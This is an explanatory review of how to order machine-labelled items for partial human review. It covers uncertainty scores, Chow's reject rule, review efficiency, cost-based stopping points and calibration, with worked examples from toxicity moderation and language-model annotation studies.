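# Choosing which machine outputs people should check first when they cannot check them all

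## A machine labels everything and a person checks some of it

In selective review, a machine labels every item in a large set, and people check some of those labels and correct the wrong ones. The unchecked labels are left unchanged. Websites use this method to moderate comments, and researchers use it to label collections of texts and images. People can rarely check everything, so someone has to decide which labels they check first. That decision can change the accuracy of the final set a good deal, even with the same machine and the same number of checks.

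Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) studied comment moderation in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*. They trained classifiers on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and then ran them on comments from about 50 English-language news sites. For each comment, the classifier gives a probability p that the comment is toxic. Moderators check the comments with the highest p(1 − p), which peaks when p is 0.5. Suppose three comments have probabilities of 0.03, 0.55 and 0.97. The classifier labels the first harmless and the other two toxic. The comment at 0.55 scores about 0.25, and the other two score about 0.03 each. If the moderators have time to check only one of the three, they check the one at 0.55, and the classifier's labels for the other two are final.

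Each comment here is an *item*, the machine's output for it is the *machine label*, and the moderator is the *reviewer*. The *review score* is p(1 − p). The *review queue* is the list of items sorted by this score, with the items to check first at the top. The *budget*, α, is the share of all items that people can check. It is a third in the toy case and ranges from 0.1% to 20% in the experiments. Checking stops at the *cut-off*, the review score at which the budget runs out. *Joint accuracy* is the share of labels that are right in the final set, after corrections. It depends on *machine accuracy* (the share of items the machine gets right alone), the budget, and how many of the reviewed labels were wrong.

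Kivlichan and colleagues also tried using p itself as the review score, instead of a measure of doubt, which puts the comment at 0.97 on top. A site that removes nothing without a moderator's approval might want to choose some comments this way, since otherwise the worst ones would stay online until a moderator reached them.

No moderators took part in these experiments. The team assumed a reviewer who labels every comment correctly, as most of this literature does. Accuracy can also be misleading when the events being detected are rare. Only about 2.5% of the news-site comments were toxic, so a machine that called every comment harmless would be right about 97.5% of the time. Half of the ten classifiers in the study did worse than that, scoring between 96.3% and 96.7% on these comments. Partly for this reason, Kivlichan and colleagues preferred a measure of how well the combined system ranks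 toxic comments above harmless ones. Joint accuracy also counts every error equally. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should depend on whether a reviewer can do anything about an error, how much harm it does, and what the review costs, as well as the chance that the output is wrong.

The reviewer's part has a formal definition. Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024), in *AI, Meet Human*, a survey of systems in which people and machines decide together, describe human overseeing as a function with two possible values:

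ρ_H : X × Y_M × Z × F_M → {accept, reject}

X is the item, Y_M is the machine label, Z is the reviewer's expertise and F_M is the machine. Reviewers often cannot inspect the machine or simply ignore it, in which case F_M can be omitted. Rejecting the machine's label identifies the correct one when there are only two options, such as toxic and harmless, but with more than two the reviewer also has to supply the correct label.

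This definition covers what happens once a person looks at an item, but not which items they look at. Punzi and colleagues note that nobody can oversee every prediction and that the conventional remedy is to let the machine call a person in. The review queue is a simple form of that remedy.

### Correcting labels, training a model, estimating accuracy

Researchers use the same review scores for three different aims, and readers can easily apply a result from one aim to another where it does not hold. *Correction* means making the labels in the current batch as accurate as the budget allows. *Active learning* means choosing items for people to label so that a model trained on those labels does better on future items. *Estimation* means using a few human labels to learn something about the whole set, such as how accurate the machine is or what share of the comments is toxic.

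Andersen and Maalej (2023), in *Design Patterns for Machine Learning Based Systems with Human-in-the-Loop*, place active learning in a system's training stage and correction, which they call active moderation, in its operation. In active learning, the model ranks unlabelled items by how much their labels should improve it, people label the top few, and the developers retrain the model. This repeats until the budget runs out or the accuracy is acceptable. Correction is used when the trained model still falls short of the accuracy the task needs. The two are easy to confuse because both commonly rank items by the model's uncertainty.

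Suppose a commenter writes of a footballer that "someone should lock this clown in a zoo", and the classifier puts the chance of toxicity at 0.52. Another account then posts the same sentence with an exclamation mark, and the classifier gives it 0.51. If the goal is to correct mistakes, the copy matters about as much as the original, because each label is close to a coin toss and decides whether a real comment stays up. (A program that spots duplicates could apply the moderator's ruling to the copy and save the review, but the correction would matter just as much.) If the goal is to train the classifier, the copy adds very little once the model has learned from the original. The reviewer would do more good by checking an unfamiliar kind of comment, even one about which the classifier was less doubtful. Andersen and Maalej warn that models that select their own training data may pick redundant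 items or outliers.

Checking the most doubtful labels first helps reviewers correct errors, but it can give a misleading estimate of the error rate. Suppose the machine has mislabelled 100 of 1,000 comments, and reviewers check the 100 most doubtful and find 50 errors. They can correct half of all the errors, but the 50% error rate among the labels they checked is far above the machine's overall rate of 10%. A *random check* of the same size, meaning a review of items drawn by chance whatever their score, would give a fair estimate of the error rate but correct only about 10 of the 100 errors. Reviewers can still use doubt to choose items for estimation if the calculation accounts for each item's chance of selection. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), which deals with the errors that machine labels bring into research conclusions, uses the model's stated certainty to pick between 25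 and 1,000 texts for human labelling.

The boundary between correction and estimation is not strict. In *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025) aim to correct labels and say they are neither fitting a model nor doing statistical inference. Yet their method must use randomly drawn items to estimate the machine's errors before it can decide where reviewing may stop.

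### From Chow's rule to language-model labels

Sending doubtful cases to a person is an old idea. Chow (1957) treated machine reading of characters as a statistical decision problem and assigned weights to three outcomes: a correct reading, an error, and a rejection, in which the machine does not name the character. His later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), gave the best rule for rejecting and a general relation between errors and rejections. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) state the rule that the machine computes the probability of every class and rejects the item if the largest probability is below a threshold T. A rejected item typically goes to a more expensive procedure, such as classification by hand.

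The rule minimizes the average penalty. Suppose an error carries a penalty of 1, a right label 0 and a rejection R, as in the model that Punzi and colleagues set out. If the machine's label is right with probability c, accepting it carries an average penalty of 1 − c, while rejecting it carries a penalty of R whatever c is. Rejecting the label is therefore better when c is below 1 − R, so the threshold T is 1 − R. If the penalty for a review is a fifth of the penalty for an error, T is 0.8.

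A review queue keeps this order but uses a different rule for when to stop. Chow's rule uses the cost of a review to set the cut-off, which determines how many items are reviewed. Kivlichan and colleagues fix the number of reviews first and get the cut-off from that. Candès and colleagues start with the share of errors the user will tolerate and look for a cut-off that leaves no more than that. When items are scored by the machine's doubt about its own labels, all three methods sort them the same way and differ only in where they stop.

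Chow proved the rule optimal on the assumption that the probabilities are exact. On that assumption, the error rate can also be calculated without checking any labels, because one in ten of the items with a probability of 0.9 is wrong, one in five of those with 0.8, and so on. Real classifiers only estimate these probabilities. Fumera and colleagues showed that when the estimates are too high for one class and too low for another, the machine keeps items it should reject and rejects items it should keep, and no single value of T corrects both mistakes. They proposed a separate threshold for each class. On satellite-style images of farmland with five kinds of ground cover, this beat the single threshold at every rejection rate, but they tuned the thresholds on the same test pixels they reported results on, which favors the more flexible rule.

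The rule also assigns the same penalty, R, to every rejection, regardless of how likely the reviewer is to label the item correctly. This does no harm if reviewers never err, or err equally often on every item. But if they err more often on the items the machine is least certain about, ranking by the machine's uncertainty alone no longer gives the best order.

Later research on *selective prediction* kept the threshold but often left out the person. *Rejection via learning density ratios* describes the usual approach, in which the model declines to predict whenever its confidence score falls below a set value, which requires good probability estimates. This approach doesn't cover what happens to the declined items. In *Efficient, Uncertainty-based Moderation of Neural Networks Text Classifiers*, Andersen and Maalej (2022) have a human moderator decide whenever the classifier's uncertainty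 is above a threshold, and otherwise keep the classifier's label.

Having a language model label everything and a person check some of it is now routine. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) calls this the dominant way of combining people and language models in annotation, though the paper itself relies on agreement between independent models. Unlike in Chow's setting, a written answer does not come with a probability of being right. Candès and colleagues ask the model to state its confidence in words or numbers. *ACT as Human* (2025) has a second model estimate the probability that each label is wrong, and people then correct likely errors within a fixed budget. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a slower reasoning model between the quick model and the person. Items with low uncertainty keep the quick model's label, those in the middle go to the reasoning model, and only the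 most uncertain go to a person.

The amount of human work this saves varies widely. Zeng and colleagues report a 78.5% lower annotation cost than with experts alone on a set of mathematics problems, with the error held below 5%. Candès and colleagues also aimed for at most 5% errors. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to spot misinformation and to identify the stance of headlines on global warming and the political bias of articles. Experts still had to label between 72% and 86% of the items in these three social science tasks. One result measures cost and the other the number of expert labels, but they differ so much that quoting any single figure for what selective review saves could mislead.

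Both teams treat the human label as the truth. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a working annotation system in online retail with a controlled budget for human review. It also treats the human label as the truth, though it acknowledges that human labels can be inconsistent, especially where the rules are subjective.

### Scarce reviews and clustered errors

The order in which people check items matters because they can check only some of them and errors are concentrated at some review scores. If people could check everything, the final labels would be the same in any order. Every order would do as well as a random check if errors were spread evenly over the review scores. A random check finds 10% of the errors in 10% of the items, so accuracy rises linearly with the number of items checked.

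In 2022 experiments, Andersen and Maalej trained three neural networks to label Wikipedia comments, film reviews and newsgroup posts, and found that errors were strongly concentrated among the more uncertain labels. In a random pair of one wrong and one right label, the wrong one had the higher uncertainty roughly 84% to 92% of the time, depending on the network, the texts and the measure of uncertainty. Reviewing the uncertain items first cut the human workload by up to 73.3% compared with random review. However, the strongest network still made many errors with high certainty on film reviews. Its certainty there averaged 98% when it was right and 86% when it was wrong.

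Language-model labels are also wrong more often when the model is less certain, but the difference is smaller. Candès and colleagues tested a rule that replaces the machine label with an expert's wherever GPT-4o's stated uncertainty is 10% or more. On the global-warming headlines, GPT-4o was wrong on 24.8% of all items. The rule sent 37.5% of the items to experts and left errors in 10.1% of the whole set. These figures imply that the machine was wrong on about 39% of the items sent to experts and about 16% of the rest, so reviewing 37.5% of the headlines caught 59% of the errors. On the misinformation task, the difference was much smaller, with error rates of 23% among the items sent to experts and 14% among the rest. Reviewing half of those items caught 62% of the errors, whereas a random half would have caught 50%. Newer models may well make fewer errors, but a lower error rate does not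 show whether the remaining errors are concentrated where stated certainty is low.

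## What a limited number of reviews buys

The accuracy that a round of reviews adds depends on how many items people check and on how much more often they are right than the machine on those items. Let m_R be machine accuracy on the reviewed items, m_U machine accuracy on the rest, and h_R reviewer accuracy on the reviewed items. Before anyone checks anything, the machine's accuracy on the whole set is the average of its accuracy on the two parts, weighted by their sizes:

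Acc = (1 − α) × m_U + α × m_R

After the review, the reviewer's answers have replaced the machine's on the reviewed items, and the rest are as they were:

Joint accuracy = (1 − α) × m_U + α × h_R

Subtracting the first line from the second removes the unreviewed items and leaves

Joint accuracy = Acc + α × (h_R − m_R)

If the reviewer never errs, h_R is 1, and the bracket becomes 1 − m_R, the share of reviewed items on which the machine was wrong. Kivlichan and colleagues call this share *review efficiency*, and they derive the version of the identity for a perfect reviewer:

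Joint accuracy = Acc + α × review efficiency

Both versions are accounting identities, so they hold for any way of choosing the items, whether or not the machine's probabilities are any good. The machine determines Acc and the staff determine α, so with a perfect reviewer, the order of the queue can affect final accuracy only through review efficiency. With a fallible reviewer, the bracket can be negative, in which case reviews make the final labels worse.

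### A hundred reviews of a thousand items

Suppose a machine labels 1,000 items and gets 850 right. People have time for 100 reviews and make no mistakes. If they pick the 100 items at random, they find 15 errors on average, because 15% of the labels are wrong. Joint accuracy rises from 85% to 86.5%. If a review score puts 45 errors among the first 100 items, joint accuracy is 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.45, or 89.5%. A perfect order would put every wrong label ahead of every right one. All 100 reviews would then find an error, and joint accuracy would reach 95%.

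No order can do better than that, since a review corrects at most one label. Any plan to get this set to 99% accuracy therefore needs at least 140 reviews, however good the review score is.

Review efficiency differs from the share of all errors that people find, which Kivlichan and colleagues call review effectiveness. In the example, the order with 45 errors in its first 100 has a review efficiency of 45%, but those are only 30% of the machine's 150 errors. A queue can have a high review efficiency and still barely improve overall accuracy. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) describes a system that looks for animals in wildlife-camera pictures from the Serengeti. The system sent people 1,297 of about 150,000 pictures. The model was right on 57.7% of those and on 97.8% of the rest, so about 42% of the reviews would catch an error. But the budget was under 1% of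 the pictures, so by the identity even a perfect reviewer would add less than 0.4 percentage points to overall accuracy.

### How accuracy grows with the budget

To follow the example past the first 100 reviews, suppose the successive hundreds in the queue contain 45, 30, 20, 15, 12, 9, 7, 5, 4 and 3 errors. With a perfect reviewer, joint accuracy grows as follows:

| Budget | Random order | Order by review score | Perfect order |
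|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.0% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 10% | 86.5% | 89.5% | 95.0% |
| 20% | 88.0% | 92.5% | 100% |
| 40% | 91.0% | 96.0% | 100% |
| 60% | 94.0% | 98.1% | 100% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Random order gives a straight line. Perfect order gains one point for each 1% of items reviewed until people have found every error, at 15%, and then stays flat. Ordering by review score gives a curve that rises quickly at first and then levels off. All three meet once people have checked every item. The review score's lead over random order grows as long as the next items in the queue are wrong more often than the set as a whole. Here it peaks at 5 points, after 300 to 400 reviews.

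Researchers often compress such curves into one number. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) divides the area between the review score's curve and the random-order line by the area between the perfect curve and the same line. The result, the prediction rejection ratio, is 1 for a perfect order, 0 for a random one, and negative if the score is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. For the queue above it is about 0.52. But at a budget of 10%, the queue yields only 30 more corrections than a random order, while a perfect order would yield 85 more, so the queue achieves 35% of the possible gain. The two figures differ because the ratio averages over every budget from 0% to 100%, most of which are unrealistic. A team that can check a tenth of its items is better off comparing review scores at that budget.

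Researchers who study selective prediction draw a similar curve, but theirs shows accuracy only on the items the machine keeps. Dropping items at random leaves that accuracy unchanged on average, so the random line is flat. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) explains that this random line slopes only when someone answers the rejected items correctly. In the example, dropping the first 100 items leaves 795 right labels out of 900, or 88.3%, while correcting them gives 895 out of 1,000, or 89.5%.

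The levelling-off also shows up in real data. Candès and colleagues tested the rule that sends experts every item with a machine uncertainty of at least 10%, and also tried a cut-off of 5%. They ran both on their three sets of texts and on two sets of photographs, ImageNet and ImageNet v2, labelled by the image classifier ResNet-152. The review efficiency at each cut-off can be calculated from the errors left, using the identity.

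| Set | Wrong in whole set | Uncertainty 10% or more: share of items | Wrong among these | Uncertainty 5% to 10%: share of items | Wrong among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias | 37.7% | 82.2% | 42% | 9.4% | 20% |
| Global warming | 24.8% | 37.5% | 39% | 37.4% | 25% |
| Misinformation | 18.6% | 49.6% | 23% | 47.8% | 15% |
| ImageNet | 21.7% | 39.7% | 47% | 7.5% | 15% |
| ImageNet v2 | 35.3% | 54.0% | 58% | 7.0% | 24% |

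In every set, reviewers find fewer errors per item in the second batch than in the first, but the size of the second batch varies a lot. For misinformation, lowering the cut-off from 10% to 5% raises the workload from about half of the items to 97%, while for the photographs it adds only 7 or 8 percentage points. Anyone setting a cut-off by score first needs to count how many items lie above it.

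If the second judge makes mistakes, joint accuracy equals that judge's own accuracy once every output is handed over, and it can start to fall before then. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) sent a small model's least certain answers to another language model, Gemma 4 31B-it, instead of a person. On 1,218 prompts, the small model alone was right 92.7% of the time and Gemma 87.5%. Handing over 10% of the prompts raised joint accuracy to 93.4%, but handing over 50% lowered it to 87.7%. These changes imply that Gemma was right about 7 points more often than the small model on the least certain 10% of prompts, and about 14 points less often on the next 40%.

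### When the next review is not worth its price

A fixed budget limits how many items people can check but gives no reason to check that many. To decide how many are worth checking, let c be the cost of one review and L the loss, in the same units, from one error left in the final set. Reviewing an item saves L × expected gain on average and costs c, so people should work down the queue and stop when the expected gain falls below c/L. With a perfect reviewer, this is Chow's rule with c/L as the penalty for a rejection.

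Suppose a review costs $0.50 and an error costs $4. The cut-off is then an expected gain of 12.5%, or 12.5 errors removed per hundred reviews. In the queue above, the first hundred reviews cost $50 and remove 45 errors worth $180. The fourth hundred removes 15 errors worth $60, which still covers the $50 cost, but the fifth removes only 12, worth $48. Stopping after 400 reviews prevents $440 in errors at a cost of $200, a net benefit of $240. Checking all 1,000 items would reduce the net benefit to $100.

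The average error rate over the reviews already done is a poor guide to when to stop. After 500 reviews, people have found errors in 122 items, or nearly a quarter. That is about twice the rate needed for a review to pay for itself, yet the last hundred reviews lost money. Even over all 1,000 items, the average is 15%, still above break-even. In random order, every review has the same 15% chance of finding an error, so there is no point at which reviews start to lose money. At these prices, a team without a useful review score would be right to check everything, but would end up $140 worse off than a team that sorts first.

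In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) prove that people who can check k items should choose the k with the largest expected savings, leaving out any whose expected saving is not positive. If they work from the largest expected saving to the smallest, each review is expected to save no more than the one before it. Here k is only an upper limit, so a manager who requires staff to fill the day with reviews can make them check items when doing so costs more than it saves. The proof assumes that the saving on one item does not depend on which others people check, so it would not cover a site that copies one ruling to many identical comments.

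Prices are often hard to state in advance, and a team may find it easier to say how many people it has. Punzi and colleagues report that the two formulations are equivalent in theory. A budget implies a ratio between the cost of a review and the cost of an error, which can be worth working out. In the example, stopping after 400 items makes sense if a review costs between 12% and 15% of an error, while stopping after 100 makes sense only if it costs between 30% and 45%. If a team can review only 100 items but thinks a review costs less than 30% of an error, it has too few reviewers.

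When a label has two possible values, the rule gives a range of probabilities to review. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, assume exact probabilities and a perfect reviewer, and find that one review adds min(p, 1 − p) correct labels on average. Ranking items by this gain gives the same order as ranking them by p(1 − p). At a cut-off of 12.5%, people check the items with p between 0.125 and 0.875 and keep the machine's label for the rest. The number of items to check depends on how the probabilities are spread. In Muric and Minton's system for matching records, most pairs scored close to 0 or 1, so relatively few would need a person, and reviews beyond those few would add little.

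So far every review has taken the same time, but doubtful items may well take longer. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* puts its difficult wildlife pictures at about 5 to 10 seconds each and the easy ones at 1 second. It then compares about 3 hours of reviewing a month with 302 hours for all 109,000 pictures, but the larger figure assumes 10 seconds for every picture. Nearly all the pictures are easy, so at 1 second for each of those the total is closer to 33 hours, and the system saves about 30 hours a month instead of 300. When the budget is a number of hours, it also makes sense to sort by expected gain per minute. An item with a gain of 0.3 that takes 5 seconds should come before one with a gain of 0.4 that takes 10.

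### Errors that do different amounts of harm

If a missed threat and a false alarm do different amounts of harm, the review score must be the expected loss, which is the probability that the label is wrong multiplied by the harm from that kind of error. Ranking outputs this way can reverse the order they would have if ranked by probability of error alone.

Yu and colleagues give the example of a classifier for the Columbia River, in the northwestern United States, that uses weather and river flow to predict whether the water will be warmer than 18°C, which can harm migrating salmon. They assign a loss of 100 to a missed warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to a review, as illustrative values rather than measured ones. If the reviewer is perfect, a day the classifier calls safe is worth checking when the chance of error is above 1%, and a day it calls too warm is worth checking only when that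 chance is above 33.3%. A "safe" day with a 2% chance of error therefore goes ahead of a "too warm" day with a 40% chance, because its expected loss is 2 rather than 1.2.

A queue built this way can look bad by the usual measure and still reduce costs. In one test on 1,208 days, a learned estimate of error risk selected 44% of the days for a simulated reviewer. The classifier was right on about 93.1% of those days and 92.7% of all days, so review efficiency was slightly lower than it would have been with random checks. But the reviews caught the expensive errors, so with a perfect reviewer the average daily cost fell by 78.4% compared with no review. By the same figures, random checks of the same number of days would have cut it by about 27%.

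Much of that saving did not need reviewers. Calling a day safe has an expected loss of 100p, where p is the probability that the water is too warm, and calling it too warm has an expected loss of 3(1 − p). The second is smaller whenever p is above about 2.9%. Yu and colleagues found that a cost-sensitive threshold of this kind reduced the daily loss to 0.596 without any reviews. The learned estimate with its reviews reached 0.567. A simpler rule that used the classifier's own certainty did better than either, at 0.416, while sending only 31% of the days to review. It seems sensible to choose labels by expected loss first and build the review queue afterwards, because otherwise reviewers spend time on decisions that a different threshold would have settled.

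Changing the labels also changes which items people should review first. If the machine always picks the label with the lower expected loss, that loss is largest where the two labels have equal expected losses, at p = 2.9% here instead of 50%. Muric and Minton make a related point about F1, a score that combines the share of positive items a classifier finds with the share of its positive labels that are right. The threshold that maximizes F1 is half the F1 it achieves, so a system whose best F1 is 0.6 should call items positive from p = 0.3. The most useful reviews are then no longer centred on p = 0.5.

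*How do you feel?* (Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues, 2023) tried to measure how bad these outcomes are by surveying social media users about a fictional platform's decisions on 40 tweets. Users could choose any number to show how strongly they agreed or disagreed with each decision. After rescaling, hate speech that the platform missed scored −28.08, a harmless post wrongly labelled hateful scored −16.69, and a post held for a human moderator scored −4.82. If these scores reflect how bad each outcome is, a post labelled harmless is worth reviewing when the chance of error is above 17%, and a post labelled hateful when it is above 29%.

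These numbers are shaky, though. With a scale capped at 100, the same calculation gives cut-offs of 26% and 32%. Lammerts and colleagues also conclude in their discussion that users mind wrongful flagging more than missed hate speech, but their table shows the opposite. The best amount of review depended heavily on how they counted correct decisions. When they credited the machine for being right, as the users did, it was best to send moderators nothing or almost nothing. When they counted only the harm from errors, it was best to send 20% to 32% of posts, at least on data like the training data. Their formula gives no credit for the correct labels moderators supply, so in the first case reviews look less valuable than they would if judged by joint accuracy.

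### Kivlichan and colleagues' test on toxic comments

The 2021 study by Kivlichan and colleagues that introduced review efficiency also tests in detail how much a small number of reviews can achieve. Its ten classifiers are old by now, since all of them build on BERT, a language model from 2018. They combine five ways of estimating uncertainty with two ways of training. One of the training methods, focal loss, gives more weight to difficult comments so that the many easy, harmless ones do not dominate training.

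Kivlichan and colleagues tested the classifiers on comments from Wikipedia and from news sites. The Wikipedia collection has 223,549 comments from 2004 to 2015, of which 9.6% are toxic. The news-site comments date from 2015 to 2017, and the paper gives their number as both one million and 1,999,514 in different places. The training comments all came from Wikipedia, so the news-site comments simulate using a classifier on unfamiliar text. At each of eight review limits, the simulated moderator corrected the top of the queue, once with the comments sorted by uncertainty and once by predicted toxicity.

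AUROC, the ranking measure preferred to accuracy, is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one. A related measure, AUPRC, puts more weight on how well the system finds the rare toxic comments. Sorting by uncertainty instead of toxicity raised joint AUROC by about 0.01 and joint AUPRC by about 0.05. On Wikipedia, changing the review order improved AUROC more than any change of classifier did at every review budget, partly because the classifiers' AUROCs without review were so close, ranging from 0.973 to 0.974.

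The gain in review efficiency is much larger, at more than 30 percentage points. By the identity, at a budget of 1%, finding 30 more errors in every 100 reviews adds 0.3 points to joint accuracy. That is a small gain for the whole site, but moderators spend much less of their time on comments that the classifier had already labelled correctly.

Sorting by uncertainty had a smaller advantage in review efficiency at larger budgets, and the advantage could reverse. With ordinary training, sorting by toxicity overtook it at a budget of about 2% on the news sites. Kivlichan and colleagues suggest that this happened because the classifiers raised false alarms more often than they missed toxic comments. A reviewer who works through the comments predicted to be toxic will eventually find those false alarms. The reversal did not occur with focal loss. Sorting by uncertainty also kept its lead in AUROC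 at large budgets.

The location of the crossover on Wikipedia is less clear. The captions give 2% for review efficiency, 10% for joint accuracy and about 15% for the share of errors found. Under the identity, all three measures must cross at the same budget for any single classifier, so either the captions compare different classifiers or at least one is wrong. According to the main text, the crossover comes much earlier on the news sites than on Wikipedia, which fits the larger figures.

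A crossover also suggests that the classifier overestimates the toxicity of some comments. If its probabilities were exact, no order could find more errors on average than sorting by p(1 − p). The toxicity order can do so only if comments with a high p are harmless more often than p implies, or comments with a low p are toxic less often than p implies. A team that finds more errors with a cruder order should therefore check the probabilities before it abandons sorting by p(1 − p).

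The classifiers' AUROC fell from about 0.97 on Wikipedia to between 0.77 and 0.80 on the news sites. Their accuracy rose from 92–95% to 96–98% because toxic comments were rarer there. Ordering comments by uncertainty also worked less well on the news sites, but the drop was smaller. Averaged from the first error found to the last, the plain classifier's review efficiency was about 41% on Wikipedia and 36% on the news sites. Random checks would have found an error in 7.7% and 3.7% of reviews, respectively. The queue therefore still found errors far faster than random checks on unfamiliar text, at least with a moderator who is always right.

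Kivlichan and colleagues wanted the methods tested with real moderators, who may find some comments hard to rate for reasons that the classifier's uncertainty does not capture. Punzi and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had thoroughly investigated how much such rejection methods help when people take part. The two 2026 studies on costs and thresholds, by Yu and colleagues and by Muric and Minton, also simulate their reviewers, and Yu and colleagues say tests with real reviewers are still needed.

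*When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) uses reviews that people wrote for 3,408 papers submitted to a machine learning conference in 2019 and 2021. It splits the judgment of each paper into ten aspects, has a language model assess all ten, and adds the human assessment for only some of them. With human assessments of three aspects per paper, the average error came within 0.013 of the error with all ten. This reduces how much people check in each paper, but they still have to look at every paper. The reviewers had written their assessments years earlier, without seeing a model's answer or having a queue to work through.

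## Ordering by the machine's certainty

Sorting a queue by the machine's certainty requires one number per item. With three or more possible labels, several methods can turn the label probabilities into that number, and they can rank the same items differently.

### Top probability, margin and entropy

Suppose a classifier sorts comments into harmless, insulting and threatening, and gives one comment probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. It labels the comment harmless, since that is the likeliest option. The *top probability* is the probability of the chosen label, 0.60. The *margin* is the gap between the two likeliest labels, 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30. *Entropy* measures how widely the probability is spread over all the labels:

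H = −Σ p_k ln p_k = −(0.60 ln 0.60 + 0.30 ln 0.30 + 0.10 ln 0.10) ≈ 0.90

Entropy is 0 when one label has all the probability. With three labels, it peaks at ln 3, about 1.10, when all three are equally likely. Reviewers therefore start with the outputs with the lowest top probability, the lowest margin or the highest entropy. The table lists the comment above as comment A and adds two more.

| Comment | Probabilities | Top probability | Margin | Entropy |
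|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.50, 0.48, 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| C | 0.48, 0.27, 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 1.05 |

Top probability and margin both put B ahead of A. Entropy puts A ahead of B because B's probability is almost entirely on two labels, while A's extends to a third. Top probability also puts C ahead of B, but margin reverses that order.

If the probabilities are exact, the chance that the label is wrong is 1 minus the top probability, which is 40% for A, 50% for B and 52% for C. Ordering by top probability, lowest first, is then best for a reviewer who never errs, as in Chow's rule. Ordering by margin or entropy can find more errors only if the probabilities are inexact. With two labels, all three scores give the same order as the p(1 − p) that Kivlichan and colleagues used.

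### Good order from bad percentages

A machine is *calibrated* if its certainty scores match the actual share of right answers, so that 80% of the answers it scores at 80% are right. A queue ordered by these scores can work without calibration, as long as wrong answers tend to have lower scores than right ones.

A machine can overstate its certainty and still put items in a useful order for checking. Suppose it labels 300 items, assigning a certainty of 99% to 100 of them, 95% to another 100 and 90% to the rest, and gets 90%, 75% and 55% of them right. The certainties are too high by 9, 20 and 35 points. The usual measure of this, *expected calibration error*, is the average gap weighted by the number of items in each group, which here is about 21 points. But the groups with lower certainty do contain more errors. If people can check 100 items, they check the 90% group and find 45 of the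 80 errors, as many as they would if the machine had assigned that group an accurate 55%. By contrast, a machine that is right on 80% of all items and assigns 80% to every one is perfectly calibrated, but its queue is no better than a random one because every item has the same certainty.

Bad calibration matters when people use the scores to decide when to stop checking. At the costs in the earlier example, a review is worth its cost if the chance of an error is above 12.5%. The certainties stated here imply error chances of 10%, 5% and 1%, so a team that believed them would check nothing. The real chances are 45%, 25% and 10%. The first two are above 12.5%, so 200 reviews are justified.

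Researchers measure the order alone with AUROC, here used to detect errors rather than toxic comments. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right label has a higher certainty than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The 220 right and 80 wrong labels in the example make 17,600 pairs. The right label has the higher certainty in 9,675 of them, and 5,250 are ties, so the AUROC is (9,675 + 2,625) / 17,600, or about 0.70. A random order scores 0.5, and a perfect order scores 1.

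Better ranking can come with worse calibration in real measurements too. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) compares many ways of measuring a language model's uncertainty, several of which use the probabilities of *tokens*, the words or word fragments that the model writes one at a time. On one set of questions, perplexity, which is based on the average token probability, had an AUROC of 0.71 and a calibration error of 74 points. The probability of the whole answer had a smaller calibration error, 52 points, but a lower AUROC, 0.68. A team with a fixed number of reviews should probably prefer perplexity here, despite its worse calibration.

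### A ceiling on review efficiency with two labels

Calibration also limits how many errors reviewers can expect to find. Suppose a calibrated machine always gives the likelier of two labels. Its certainty q is then at least 0.5, and among items with certainty q it is wrong on a share 1 − q, which is at most 0.5. Expected review efficiency is the average of 1 − q over the reviewed items, so it can't exceed 0.5, even at the top of the queue.

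By the identity for a perfect reviewer, checking a share α of the items can therefore raise joint accuracy by at most α/2 when there are two labels. Checking a tenth of the items adds no more than 5 points on average. With K possible labels, the top probability can be as low as 1/K, so the limit rises to α(1 − 1/K), which is about 0.67α for three labels and 0.999α for the thousand labels of ImageNet.

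In a small batch of two-label items, reviewers can find errors in more than half by luck. If they keep finding that many in a large group, either the machine's certainty is badly calibrated, or the queue uses information the machine didn't use to choose its labels, or the machine is set to give the less likely label because one kind of error does more harm. Swapping every label in the group would make the set more accurate without further reviews, but in the last case it could also increase the total harm from errors.

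### Getting a certainty from a language model

*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists four sources of certainty for a language model's written answers: the probabilities of the tokens, agreement among several answers, the model's internal activations, and the model's assessment of its own answer. Using activations requires access to the inside of the model. The other three methods don't, though using token probabilities from outside requires the supplier to release them. A second model can also assess the answer in place of the model that wrote it.

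Token probabilities require the least extra computation because the model already produces them. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tested a score taken from the first token of the answer on short factual questions, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The score's mean AUROC was 0.82. Agreement in meaning among ten additional answers reached 0.79 but took far more computation, and stated confidence reached 0.70. The first token's lead was smaller on questions with longer and more varied answers. This points to the typical weakness of token probabilities, which is that a low one can reflect doubt about the wording as well as the answer. Not every token score is useful. One in *The Origins of Stochasticity* had an AUROC of 0.48, slightly worse than a random order.

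Asking the model to give its certainty as a percentage takes a few more tokens and works with any model, but the percentages bunch together near the top. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give nearly the maximum more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether or not they are right. In a set of 1,000 items, the score would then separate fewer than 100 from the rest. A team that can check 200 items would have to pick at least half of them more or less at random.

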